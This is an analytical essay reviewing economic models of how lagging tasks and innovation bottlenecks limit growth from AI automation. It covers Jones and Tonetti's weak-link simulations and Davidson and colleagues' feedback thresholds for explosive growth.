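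The study's best-known result is that US manufacturing TFP would have grown about twice as fast in 1997–2007, by 6.5% instead of 3.3%, if suppliers' progress had stayed as even as it was in 1977–87. These rates appear to cover five years, so the difference is roughly 0.6 percentage points a year. In a second exercise, manufacturing TFP growth rises by 0.6 points when the ten fastest-growing industries grow 20% more slowly and the slower half speed up enough to keep the average the same. The gain was 1.1 points in Acemoglu and colleagues' April 2023 draft, which weighted industries differently. They describe their magnitudes as suggestive and far from definitive.

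The study ends with a prediction, described there as "perhaps even rash", that productivity across the economy should take off if the lagging industries speed up. The reasoning is sound if the estimates are right, since faster growth among laggards would raise the average and reduce the unevenness. An extra 0.6 points a year would matter a great deal to living standards, but it is nowhere near the self-sustaining acceleration that "take-off" might suggest. For a larger effect, laggards would have to do more than return to the balance of 1977–87, or the gains would have to build up as they passed from industry to industry.

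It is also unclear whether lagging fields will speed up. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether markets tend to clear bottlenecks or make imbalances worse. Their model assumes that a supplier earns nothing extra when its customers build on its inventions, so it leaves out part of the reward in Rosenberg's account. Governments can provide such a reward. Chicago Booth Review's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* (2023) notes that clean-energy laws revived carmakers' interest in electric vehicles in the 1990s, and that the US stimulus act of 2009 put billions of dollars into batteries and charging. But moving researchers to a lagging field helps only if its problems can be solved at a reasonable cost. If drug research is slow because biology is hard, the same researchers might achieve more in electronics.

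### Doubts about the data

The study appeared with a critical comment by the economists Fernald and Piga (2023), *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*. They object first to the timing. US TFP growth slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. *Bottlenecks* tries to explain why manufacturing grew so slowly from 1997 to 2007, but most of that decade falls within the period of faster growth. Fernald and Piga trace the mismatch to the study's main source of manufacturing productivity data, which differs greatly from other datasets.

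Fernald and Piga also found anomalies in how these data divide costs among inputs such as labour and materials. Correcting the anomalies, if anything, increased the apparent harm from unevenness, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that their results hold after a correction that Fernald proposed. Even so, Fernald and Piga hesitate to rely heavily on a dataset with such unusual properties.

Their most damaging finding was that unevenness among suppliers seemed, if anything, good for growth when they repeated the analysis with better data that divide the economy into fewer, broader industries. They conclude that the harm from unbalanced innovation is an intriguing but unproven conjecture.

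The use of broad categories probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Such categories could hide real bottlenecks, for instance by averaging a stagnant battery industry with a booming electronics industry, but Acemoglu and his co-authors still find harm from unevenness when they group their US data into 30 broad industries. They also find it in a separate dataset covering eight European countries and the United States. The disagreement therefore seems to depend on which productivity figures one trusts, and Fernald and Piga have the stronger case on the US evidence. Individual bottlenecks such as the battery are real, but nobody has shown that unevenness caused the national slowdown.

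### Combining ideas from distant fields

Fields can also help one another when there is no obvious obstacle to remove. In an influential 1998 model, the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, as when plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. His example was Edison, who came up with a domestic lighting network by combining his electric light with gas companies' method of distributing gas.

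A discovery in one field gives other fields something new to combine with what they already know. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 with 100 ideas to 19,900 with 200. Most of these pairs are useless, so as knowledge grows, the scarce input becomes the ability to recognise the few combinations worth trying, and people who know one field well often know little about the others.

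Recombination can also start with a bottleneck. A flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror blurred its first images. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted to detect disease early. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) mention this case in *Bridging Distant Ideas* and then ask whether AI will lead companies to combine more distant ideas.

In this model, a company chooses how far apart the ideas it tries to combine should be. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often, but when it succeeds, it adds more to knowledge and earns more. AI performs a fraction of the research tasks, called the automation share (f), and people do the rest. AI makes every combination easier but helps most with distant ones, which encourages companies to try combining ideas that are further apart.

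But AI also speeds up competitors' research. A successful innovator in the model has a monopoly only until someone else produces the next innovation, so faster research shortens monopolies and lowers the expected reward for a risky, radical project. Under certain conditions, raising f makes companies more ambitious at first, but beyond some threshold they turn to smaller, safer improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because small improvements arrive so often, or its growth may slow if companies retreat to nearby ideas quickly enough. When each innovation adds little to knowledge, companies choose combinations that are closer together than would be best for society.

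The model has no strong bottleneck within research, because it combines the tasks with a σ of 1. If the tasks done by people limited research more severely, AI would speed up innovation less, and monopolies would shorten less. Other assumptions can also reverse the order of events. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues describe, moderately capable AI favours incremental work because it is best at filling gaps between things people already know. Only very capable AI leads scientists to attempt more novel work.

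The evidence so far is mixed as well. Bazzichi and his co-authors cite a 2026 analysis of scientific papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. They also cite a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unavailable increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. Here AI had removed a specific obstacle, and researchers moved into the area it opened up.

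## Why lagging tasks limit the gain from automation

Predicting a protein's structure is one of many tasks in developing a new drug. AlphaFold2 made that task very cheap, but drug companies must still do all the others, including tests on patients. Many economists think the whole economy works like this, and that even very capable AI would raise growth slowly as long as people have to do some of the essential tasks.

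### From O-rings to AI

The economist Michael Kremer modeled this idea in 1993, inspired partly by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, recounts this in its summary of Jones's article in the journal's Summer 2026 issue.

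In Kremer's O-ring theory, output depends on the quality of work in every task, multiplied together. If a product takes ten tasks and workers get each one right 90% of the time, all ten go right only 35% of the time. Automating one task perfectly raises this to 39%, and automating nine perfectly raises it to 90%. Each additional task automated this way adds more than the one before, which means much of the gain comes late. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) reviews later weak-link models, in which a shortage of a few inputs can hold back a whole country's productivity.

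In the 1960s, William Baumol described a related effect, now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did in Mozart's time, but musicians' pay has risen because they could otherwise work in industries where productivity has grown. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

The same mechanism slows growth. Suppose people want goods and care in equal amounts, and each of 100 workers can produce one unit of either, so the economy makes 50 of each. If workers become ten times as productive at making goods, about nine can supply all the goods while the other 91 provide care, and output of both rises to about 91. A second tenfold improvement raises output only to about 99, because only eight more workers can move into care.

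Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of US business income earned by computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over roughly the past 50 years, the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million times. Computing power became so cheap that businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on far more of it, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1. Jones also gives the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

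Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied these ideas to AI in a 2019 book chapter. Charles Jones explained in a 2025 talk at the Hoover Institution that they treat AI as a continuation of the automation that brought textile looms, steam engines and computers. Production consists of many tasks, and machines take over a growing share of them. If machines eventually do every task in producing both goods and ideas, growth can become explosive. Until then, the sectors that are hard to improve limit growth, as Bazzichi and colleagues summarise the result.

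### What perfect machines would add

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, ask what the economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. The answer follows from the standard formula for output with two inputs. With X as the output of the tasks that machines perfect, Z as the output of all the others, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before,

Y^ρ = a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ.

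In a competitive market, the price of each input equals the value of what one more unit of it adds to output, so the cost share of X is s = a·(X/Y)^ρ. The first term on the right is therefore s·Y^ρ, and the second is (1 − s)·Y^ρ.

Now let X grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero and only the second term is left. The new level of output, Y′, satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ, which gives

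Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The formula is useful because economists can observe s, unlike the weight a. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, or one-third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer. The formula gives these increases in output:

| Tasks that machines perfect | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
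| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive work (one-third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger. This would be a one-time gain, not an increase in the annual growth rate.

The journal article also has a figure of 19%, but Conversable Economist describes it as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs. That would fit the formula if σ were 0.2, the value the blog Bayesian Investor gives when discussing Jones and Tonetti's paper. At that value, perfecting one-third of GDP would add only 11%.

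The calculation understates the possible gain because it holds the output of the other tasks fixed. In practice, people who used to do cognitive work would look for other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the workforce for those tasks would double. At a σ of 0.3, total output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%, which is still a small gain for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

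The result also depends heavily on σ. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 makes the gain from cognitive work more than 12 times as large, and at 1 the gain is infinite.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to explain past growth. Each task can use either workers or machines, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching adds nothing to productivity by itself. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now benefits from machines that improve faster than people do. In the model,

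TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Baseline growth combines people's improvement with all sources of productivity growth other than better machines. For US private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate it at no more than −0.1% a year. Capital earned 35% of income, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these figures roughly account for actual TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

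To separate the effect of automation from that of people getting better at their tasks, Jones and Tonetti start with labour's measured contribution to productivity, which grew by 2.3% a year. Automation adds to this growth by letting workers concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, the amount it adds equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, that amount is 2.4%, which leaves no growth to attribute to people's improvement. The method assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first, which is plausible because things people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines.

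They then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over any new tasks. The private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost nothing, instead of 42%, so further improvement in those tasks would hardly have mattered. If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, carmakers would have lost 57% of their TFP growth up to 2017, retail and software 50% each, and computer makers 20%. Farming would have lost 28% if automation had stopped in 1950. All these figures except capital's actual share are minimum estimates.

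The weakest part of this accounting is the automation rate, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and then estimate how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. By these estimates, machines performed about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this their "heroic measurement", and they warned in a disclaimer in their January 2026 draft that the results could change once they improved it.

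The paper's checks show that the result depends heavily on σ and the automation rate. With a σ of 0.1, the lost share of TFP growth falls from 87% to 57%. With a σ of 0.5, it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The March draft gives no figure for lost growth in that case, but the same method would put the minimum loss at no more than about 3%.

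The main estimate has also changed. In the January draft, the loss was "essentially all" TFP growth, but Balsinde reports in *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February seminar, that automation accounts for around half of past growth. The idea that growth came from applying better machines to more tasks is convincing, but the 87% figure is not reliable.

### Simulations of the next century

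US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests in his journal article that innovations like these may have kept growth from slowing, and AI could be the next one. AI could also raise the growth rate, and the simulations allow for this. In the model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it has weak links too.

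Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the slower case, machines across the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the faster case, the gap is 9.5 points a year, as in the computer industry. Jones calls the faster case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the long run of exponential progress in chips.

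The numbers have changed from version to version. The table shows income per person in the baseline case as a multiple of what it would have been if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

| Version (2026) | Slower speed, 2040 | Slower speed, 2060 | Faster speed, 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January draft | 1.04 | 1.19 | – |
| March draft | 1.03 | 1.13 | 2.4 |
| Jones's slides, May | 1.04 | 1.15 | 3.2 |

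At the slower speed, AI has little effect for decades. A gain of 4% by 2040 is about 0.2 percentage points a year, between two other forecasts that Jones and Tonetti cite. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about 0.7.

In the March draft, growth at the faster speed passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones's May slides raise the 2040 growth rate to 13%. These runs start with growth of more than 4% a year around 2020, about twice the actual rate, so the US economy has not followed this path so far.

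Whether growth eventually explodes also depends on which tasks machines can ever do. Jones and Tonetti consider three end states, including full automation and a baseline. With full automation, machines take over the last task at some finite date, and growth then explodes and capital receives all income. In the baseline, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.

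The baseline's long-run growth depends on Φ, which measures how strongly progress feeds back on itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The March draft puts Φ at 2.06 for the faster speed and 0.95 for the slower one. With population growth of 1% a year, 0.95 implies that income growth slowly approaches 19% a year. The January draft put Φ above 1 even in its main case, which resembled the slower speed. A modest revision therefore changed the long-run forecast from infinite income to finite growth, while the forecast for 2060 barely moved. Ord warns about this sharp border between types of growth, and the long-run part of these simulations deserves little weight.

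In the last end state, incomplete automation, people must always do some tasks (3% of them in the simulations). Growth speeds up for decades and then falls below today's rate. Once machines produce almost unlimited amounts of everything else, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti put that improvement at 0.5% a year. At that rate, income would take about 140 years to double, compared with 35 years at today's 2%, though it would start from a much higher level. Nearly all income would go to workers, since their labor would be the only scarce input.

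At the slower speed, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whichever of the three end states it is heading for. Even with several decades of data, we could not tell which one to expect.

### Whether σ would stay low

In a passage from his journal article that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, Jones calls his perspective inherently speculative and expects it to prove wrong in many respects.

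The value of σ is an obvious possible source of error. Jones and Tonetti take it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of these studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits for σ, because the estimates already include some switching of tasks from workers to machines. But the studies all measure how businesses responded to past changes in costs, and AI may lead businesses to reorganise far more thoroughly.

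Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises this doubt more generally, arguing that some parameters the model treats as fixed may change as AI advances. His examples concern research, where AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses, but σ could change too. A task that looks like a weak link today could disappear, just as overhead shafts became unnecessary once each factory machine had its own motor.

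Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by defining tasks broadly. "Till the soil" has been a task for thousands of years, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, a reorganisation is a new procedure for an old task, so it makes machines more productive at that task but does not change σ. This definition is reasonable, but it makes it less clear that studies of capital and labour measure the relevant quantity, which is how easily one broad task can replace another.

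The history of computers is better evidence, because businesses have had decades to reorganise around them and computers' share of income still fell after 2000. This supports a σ below 1, but we can't tell from it whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

Coey also objects that the model assigns every task entirely to people or to machines, so better machines never make a worker better at a human task. A nurse who uses AI to plan a patient's care doesn't fit this description well. Jones and Tonetti could split her job into smaller tasks and count the planning as automated. But if AI does make people better at the tasks that remain, the figure of 0.5% a year, which Jones and Tonetti chose "via introspection", is too low. That figure alone determines the long-run growth rate under incomplete automation. If AI tools raised it to 2%, growth would settle at today's rate instead of a quarter of it.

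### Whether automation could go faster

Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but thinks automation will happen much sooner. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. He points to measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing increasingly long tasks, and expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030.

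The disagreement is clearest for the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that economic growth requires. Jones's counterexample is driverless cars, which are still a work in progress more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005. For cognitive work, rapid recent progress makes the slower simulation look too cautious. The claim about physical work depends on robots, whose progress Bayesian Investor extrapolates from progress in software.

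He also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This goes too far, because σ determines how tightly any scarce input limits output, and he expects other limits, such as energy, to hold back growth after 2030. Robots could greatly raise the ceiling on growth, but they would not make energy and labour-saving machines substitutes for each other.

Coey gives a different reason to expect faster automation, which is that there will be strong incentives to aim research at the weak links, as in Rosenberg's examples. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow this, because a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models a similar response. Machines learn tasks from data, and when tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks for which they have little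 data. Machines therefore improve at the lagging tasks quickly enough for automation to keep spreading. Capital's share of income also rises, because the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect. These arguments give less reason to treat Jones and Tonetti's slower speed as the default, although money can't speed up a task if no solution is within reach.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms could multiply by investing in them. This would change the model less than it seems to, because a digital worker is a machine that can do a human task, and the model already includes such machines. But automation would happen faster if firms could copy these workers cheaply and use them for many tasks at once.

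His point about self-improvement is harder to answer within the model because all ideas belong to a single stock, so advances in AI can't feed back into AI research faster than into everything else. In the multi-sector model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### New goods and the old list of tasks

Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that already existed at the start of the period, so their data can't capture tasks that arose later, such as repairing a computer. Yet much economic progress consists of new goods. If AI creates products that don't depend on the old weak links, people could spend more on those products, and the weak links might limit growth less.

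In a model with σ below 1, adding more essential tasks can lower output, since each one is another possible weak link. Jones and Tonetti therefore tried a version in which inventors create new varieties of goods and variety is valuable in itself. They say this made the model much more complicated but led to many of the same predictions.

New goods can stop lagging tasks from limiting growth only if people accept them in place of what those tasks produce. Conversable Economist notes that AI could provide unlimited on-screen entertainment but would not create more land or natural resources. Someone with unlimited films to watch still wants a house, food and medical care.

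Spending data could show whether this is happening. If AI-made goods were good substitutes for the rest of what people buy, their share of total spending would rise as they became cheaper. Computers' share of income rose for a few years in the late 1990s and then fell.

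## A model of feedback between fields

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which oddly implies that a discovery about training algorithms improves tractors as much as it improves AI. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson and colleagues instead give each field its own technology and its own β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Fields can then help one another to different degrees, and a group of them can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone.

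### Software and hardware

Take two fields: AI software, measured by how much work a program gets out of a given amount of computing, and hardware, measured by how much computing a dollar buys. The number of human researchers stays fixed. Each field follows the ideas equation, except that its growth rate now also depends on the level of the other field's technology:

growth rate of S = c₁ · H^κ₁ · S^(−β₁)

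growth rate of H = c₂ · S^κ₂ · H^(−β₂)

S is the level of software, H is the level of hardware, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponents κ₁ and κ₂ are the spillovers. If κ₁ is 0.5, for example, doubling the quality of hardware makes software grow 1.41 times as fast. Without spillovers, growth would fade in both fields, because β is above zero in each. With them, the two fields explode together if

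κ₁ · κ₂ > β₁ · β₂.

Suppose that β is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, which makes the right-hand side 0.2. If the spillovers are 0.5 each, they multiply to 0.25 and growth explodes, but if they are 0.4 each, they multiply to only 0.16 and growth fades.

An example with spillovers of 0.5 shows why the products matter. Software's growth rate falls by about 1% for each 1% that software advances and rises by 0.5% for each 1% that hardware advances, so software speeds up only while hardware is advancing more than twice as fast. Hardware's growth rate falls by 0.2% for each 1% that hardware advances and rises by 0.5% for each 1% that software advances, so hardware speeds up as long as it advances less than 2.5 times as fast as software. When the ratio of hardware's growth rate to software's is between 2 and 2.5, both fields speed up. If the ratio starts outside this range, one field speeds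 up and the other slows down until the ratio is back inside.

With spillovers of 0.4, software progress speeds up only if hardware advances more than 2.5 times as fast as software, while hardware progress speeds up only if hardware advances less than twice as fast as software. No ratio satisfies both conditions, so both fields eventually slow down.

An explosion in this sense can be very slow. If software starts growing by 10% a year and spillovers are 0.5, the equations reach infinity after about 140 years. Ten years in, software would be growing by 10.8% a year, compared with 9.4% if spillovers were 0.4 and growth was fading, a difference few people would notice. With spillovers of 1 each, the same starting rate leads to infinity in 15 years.

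### Larger networks

With more than two fields, progress in one field can feed back to it through many loops. Software might help chemists find better materials for chips, which then run better software. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, show that the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1% advance in each field speeds up the next by 0.5%, a loop with three links has a strength of 0.125. Long loops are therefore weak unless their links are strong, though a network may contain many of them.

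To combine all the routes, list the fields along the rows and columns of a table M. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which the speed of progress in field i rises when field j's technology is 1% better. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

ρ(M) > 1,

where ρ(M) is the table's largest eigenvalue. In the example with spillovers of 0.5, it is 1.04. This means that if software improves by 1% and hardware by 2.08%, the speed of progress rises by 1.04% in software and 2.16% in hardware, slightly more than the levels did in each case. With spillovers of 0.4, the eigenvalue is 0.97, so the speeds can't keep up with the levels. It is the same 1% test that Cunningham and colleagues apply to a single technology, extended to a whole network.

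A similar result holds for organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that when AI developers share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single developer's research is. In the paper's basic model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying.

Economists had studied networks of this kind before, without AI in mind. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) used citations in more than 36 million patents worldwide to map which fields build on which. They found that medical science, computing and semiconductors were among the most central of 131 fields, meaning that inventions in them do the most to help later invention elsewhere, directly or through other fields.

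Citations between two fields don't prove that one helps the other, since both may be growing at the same time. Liu and Ma therefore looked at changes in patenting that came from differences in how tax systems treat research. A field's patenting responded to earlier inventions in the fields it cites, but not to inventions in the fields that cite it, as we would expect if knowledge flows from cited fields to the fields that cite them. These spillovers were also much stronger along citations than along purchases of goods, the main links in the work by Acemoglu and his co-authors. Liu and Ma estimate that dividing US research better among fields, with more of it in semiconductors, would be worth as much to Americans as a permanent 8% rise in consumption.

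But we can't use their study to learn whether growth in the network would explode, because they assume that it doesn't. In their model, the spillovers into each field, including those from its own past work, add up to exactly 1, so doubling every technology leaves all the growth rates unchanged. Citation shares don't help either, because they always add up to 100%. They show where a field's ideas come from, but not how much those ideas speed it up.

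### The loop through the economy

In the model by Davidson and his co-authors, spillovers come from automation. Better software or chips make it possible to run more AI workers on the same budget, and those workers do research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips.

AI companies already have a small version of the economic loop. As their models improve, they can afford more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that revenue at leading AI companies has been tripling every year, although most of the money these companies spend still comes from investors. It is much less clear that AI has raised output in the rest of the economy. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their company's productivity or employment over the previous three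 years.

Together, these loops are strong enough to make growth explode if a 1% increase in the AI workforce eventually leads to more than another 1% of AI labour. Whether it does depends on what the AI workers do and on the returns to research, r, in each field.

| Where AI does all the tasks | r | Further AI labour from the first 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software research | 1 | 1% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 5% |
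| General research | 0.32 | 0.53% |
| Production of goods and services | – | 1% |

In software research, 1% more AI workers means 1% more research effort. With an r of 1, software eventually becomes 1% more efficient, so the same chips can run 1% more AI workers. In hardware research, the same extra effort makes chips 5% better.

General research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. A 1% rise in research effort raises total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.32%, and the extra output pays for more buildings and machines, which raise output further. If capital earns 40% of income and labour earns 60%, output rises by 0.32/0.6, or 0.53%, in total. As long as the economy spends a constant share of its income on chips, AI labour also grows by 0.53%.

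Production works the same way. Since labour earns 60% of income, 1% more labour raises output by 0.6% directly and by 0.6/0.6, or 1%, once capital has grown in proportion.

If AI does only some of the tasks, each effect shrinks in proportion. The condition for explosive growth is therefore

1 × software share + 5 × hardware share + 0.53 × general research share + 1 × production share > 1,

where each share is the automation share (f) in that sector. These shares cover only tasks that people would otherwise do. Work that looms and tractors took over long ago is already part of ordinary capital.

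### How much automation is enough

The weights of the four sectors add up to 7.53, so if AI takes over the same share of tasks in each, that share has to exceed 1/7.53, or 13%, for growth to become explosive. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%, and in hardware research alone it is 1/5, or 20%. Fully automating software research alone only brings the weighted sum to 1, where growth is exponential instead of explosive. Fully automating general research alone would not be enough, since its weight is only 0.53.

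The 17% threshold may look surprisingly low next to the earlier two-field example, which had the same values of β but needed spillovers of about 0.45 each. The difference arises because AI workers also help the field they came from. More efficient software and better chips each increase the number of AI researchers in both software and hardware.

Hardware counts most because chip research has been very productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the pace of doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so. So although ideas got harder to find, each doubling of effort still yielded about five doublings of density, an r of about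 5.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the impact of automating a production task. The condition above gives a factor of five. Ten is close to the ratio between hardware and general research, so they may have mixed up the two comparisons.

A forecast from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives lower probabilities for chips than the calibration suggests. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which drew on mathematical work that Halperin and Houlden had yet to publish, gave a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, 65% for the loop through better chip technology and 80% for the loop through making more chips. The 50% figure is consistent with a software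 weight of exactly 1, but if the hardware weight were reliably 5, the probability for chip technology should be much higher than 65%.

### From a threshold to a date

The growth rate rises well before AI automates enough tasks for growth to explode. Extra AI labour produces more AI labour, which produces still more, so a sum of x in the condition multiplies the growth rate by roughly 1 + x + x² + …, or 1/(1 − x). A sum of 0.5 doubles growth, and a sum of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. By this rough formula, growth doubles once AI does about 7% of the tasks in every sector. Davidson and colleagues put the figure at 8%, compared with 13% for growth to explode.

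In the simulation that has attracted the most attention, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors. Output reaches infinity within six years, which, as before, only means that the model must fail before then. The sum is 1 for software plus about 0.33 for everything else. Neither would produce explosive growth alone, since full software automation only reaches the threshold of 1 and 5% automation elsewhere falls far short of it.

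The six-year estimate is much less certain than the threshold. Davidson and colleagues match the simulation to recent trends in AI, which has been improving extremely fast, and assume unrealistically high investment rates. Lower investment would leave the threshold unchanged, because the condition only requires spending on chips to rise in proportion to output. But it would delay the explosion, because the economy would start with fewer chips. Davidson and colleagues note in their column that output may take many decades to reach infinity when the loops are only just strong enough.

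The date also depends on numbers that are very hard to measure. The threshold depends only on r, which is λ/β, but the date depends on λ and β separately. For a technology that does its own research, r is 2 whether λ and β are 1 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 0.25. With the smaller pair, an explosion from the same initial growth rate takes twice as long.

Historical data rarely help to choose between such pairs. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that US productivity and the number of researchers have risen together so steadily (with a correlation of 0.974) that the effect of adding researchers is almost impossible to separate from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. For separating the two effects, 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations.

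Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the loop within AI research. A better algorithm can start helping researchers as soon as a developer has trained a model with it. Better AI brings in money for more chips only after customers find uses for it, and someone also has to build the factories and power supplies.

### How good the inputs are

Davidson and colleagues say in their column that they take the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of progress in language models by Anson Ho and co-authors. More detailed data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have recorded how much stronger each update made it. The research organisation Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests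 developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below 1 but compatible with values above it.

Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its central estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but it had only one average rate of progress for each field, and it measured effort by counting how many people wrote relevant papers. Some of the data also measure the wrong kind of progress. The computer vision data, for instance, track reductions in the computation needed to train programs, whereas the model is about reductions in the computation needed to run them.

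For language models, Cunningham and colleagues also rely on Ho's study, which estimates that algorithms' efficiency has been tripling every year. They assume that the effort to improve algorithms has tripled every year too, which makes r equal to 1. They then ask whether today's models help research enough for software to take off by itself. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, using engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high. Newer studies of software returns are also relevant, but the table shows that the 13% threshold hardly depends on them.

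| Assumption | Threshold if AI automates all four sectors equally |
| --- | --- |
| Original values | 13.3% |
| r of 0.83 for software | 13.6% |
| r of 0.25 for general research | 13.5% |
| r of 2.5 for hardware | 19.9% |
| r of 1 for hardware | 28.3% |
| A fixed factor earns 10% of income | 13.7% |

Epoch AI estimated the value of 0.25 for general research by reanalysing the data behind Bloom and colleagues' 0.32. To count researchers, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. This is a problem because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. But even a large error in the value for general research would barely change the threshold.

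The last row adds an input in fixed supply, such as land. I take its 10% of income from capital's share, leaving labour's at 60%. This lowers the weight on production from 1 to 0.86 and the weight on general research from 0.53 to 0.46. The threshold hardly changes because most of the feedback comes from chip research, which doesn't use the fixed input in this model. If chip research needed something in fixed supply, the effect would be much larger.

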